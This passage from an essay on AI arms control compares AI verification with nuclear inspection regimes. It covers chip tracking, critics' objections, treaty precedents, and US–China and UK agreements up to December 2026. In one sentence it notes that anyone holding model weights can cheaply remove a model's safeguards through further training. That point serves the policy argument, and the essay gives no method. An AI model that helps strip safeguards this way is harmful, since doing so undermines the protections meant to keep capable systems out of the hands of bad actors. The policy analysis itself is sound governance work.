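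Inspectors at a known company also can't see a project a government runs elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would look for missing chips by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the chips countries declare, and check further with satellite pictures and electricity data. Iraq's bomb programme suggests that this search would be the hardest part.

### What the critics say

In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn object that an "IAEA for AI" would treat a general-purpose technology like a weapon. Countries could accept tight controls on nuclear power without giving up much, because it provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, but AI has uses in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that the same system could help a scientist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. An inspector who finds a capable AI model learns little about its owner's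 plans, whereas weapons-grade uranium in a country without nuclear weapons is good reason for alarm.

Klyman and Piliero's strongest point against controlling models that already exist is that software is easy to copy. They note that anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply with some further training. Inspectors could still count chips and monitor large training runs, so Afina and Lewis went too far when they concluded in 2023 that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI at all, but they were right about trained models.

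Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI's strategic value increases gradually. Even a crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas a slightly better AI model brings only a slight advantage. This makes it harder to say which breaches are serious enough to risk a crisis over. But a state also gains little from a small secret breach, which makes verification easier. This would not hold if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting advantage, a possibility they mention but consider unproven.

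Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is concerned with who makes the decisions. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and many Americans are uneasy about giving one person that power. The heads of AI companies decide on their own to release models that could eventually help other people harm millions. Gibbons wants the American government to have more time to deal with such threats. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is more urgent and harder than creating international frameworks.

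Treaties bind governments, so each government would need a law to bind its companies. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed such a law in 1998 for the treaty against chemical weapons, and that every commercial nuclear power plant in the country has two resident government inspectors. Private ownership therefore makes a treaty slower to apply, but it doesn't prevent inspection.

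Daley accepts that governments could monitor compute. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare large training runs in advance, without having to limit them. But the records that reassure a rival may also reveal how a developer trains its models. A state that hides more to protect its secrets leaves more doubt about its compliance. Better AI tools would help inspectors find breaches, but would also help them work out secrets from the same records. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite any remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

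Daley adds that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A state that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has reason to refuse even advance notice. Chatham House sees little shared interest in restraint. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its own companies through a treaty, and that China can't accept outside access to model weights and training. It thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis.

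### Imperfect bargains

Nuclear controls would have failed many of these criteria too. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after five countries had the bomb, and it has not stopped four more from getting it. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet missiles of certain ranges, and inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray lorries leaving a former missile factory, but they could not enter the factory. On-site counting of warheads became routine only in the 1990s, half a century after Hiroshima. Negotiators accepted these gaps because the alternative was no agreement, and later agreements closed some of them.

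In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher uses the treaties that cut American and Soviet arsenals as a model for decommissioning data centres. His draft treaty also includes a staged version that begins with confidence-building measures. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects AI controls because they would be imperfect, since even limited inspections could make cheating slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

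Nuclear treaties and inspection offer a weaker answer to the danger Scher and colleagues fear most. They insist that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, whereas the world has lived with four nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also say that precedents show only that states can adopt such measures, not that the measures would work for AI. Governments improved the nuclear agreements over decades in which nobody used the weapons in war, and AI developers may not give them that long.

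### What governments had agreed by December 2026

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

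The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, though the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector who examines a weapon can't tell whether a person will approve its targets in a war.

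Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
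- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, warns that the plan needs support from the United States and China.

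None of these announcements limits chips or training runs, gives foreign inspectors a right of entry or penalises breaches. The British aim of independent checks comes closest to verification, but it is still only a proposal. A useful precedent for the incident channel is the 1972 agreement to prevent clashes between the American and Soviet navies, which limited dangerous manoeuvres and required advance warning of some of them. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the advance-warning rule so that states would announce large training runs before they begin. This would not stop any runs, but each side could compare the announced runs with the data centres it can see.
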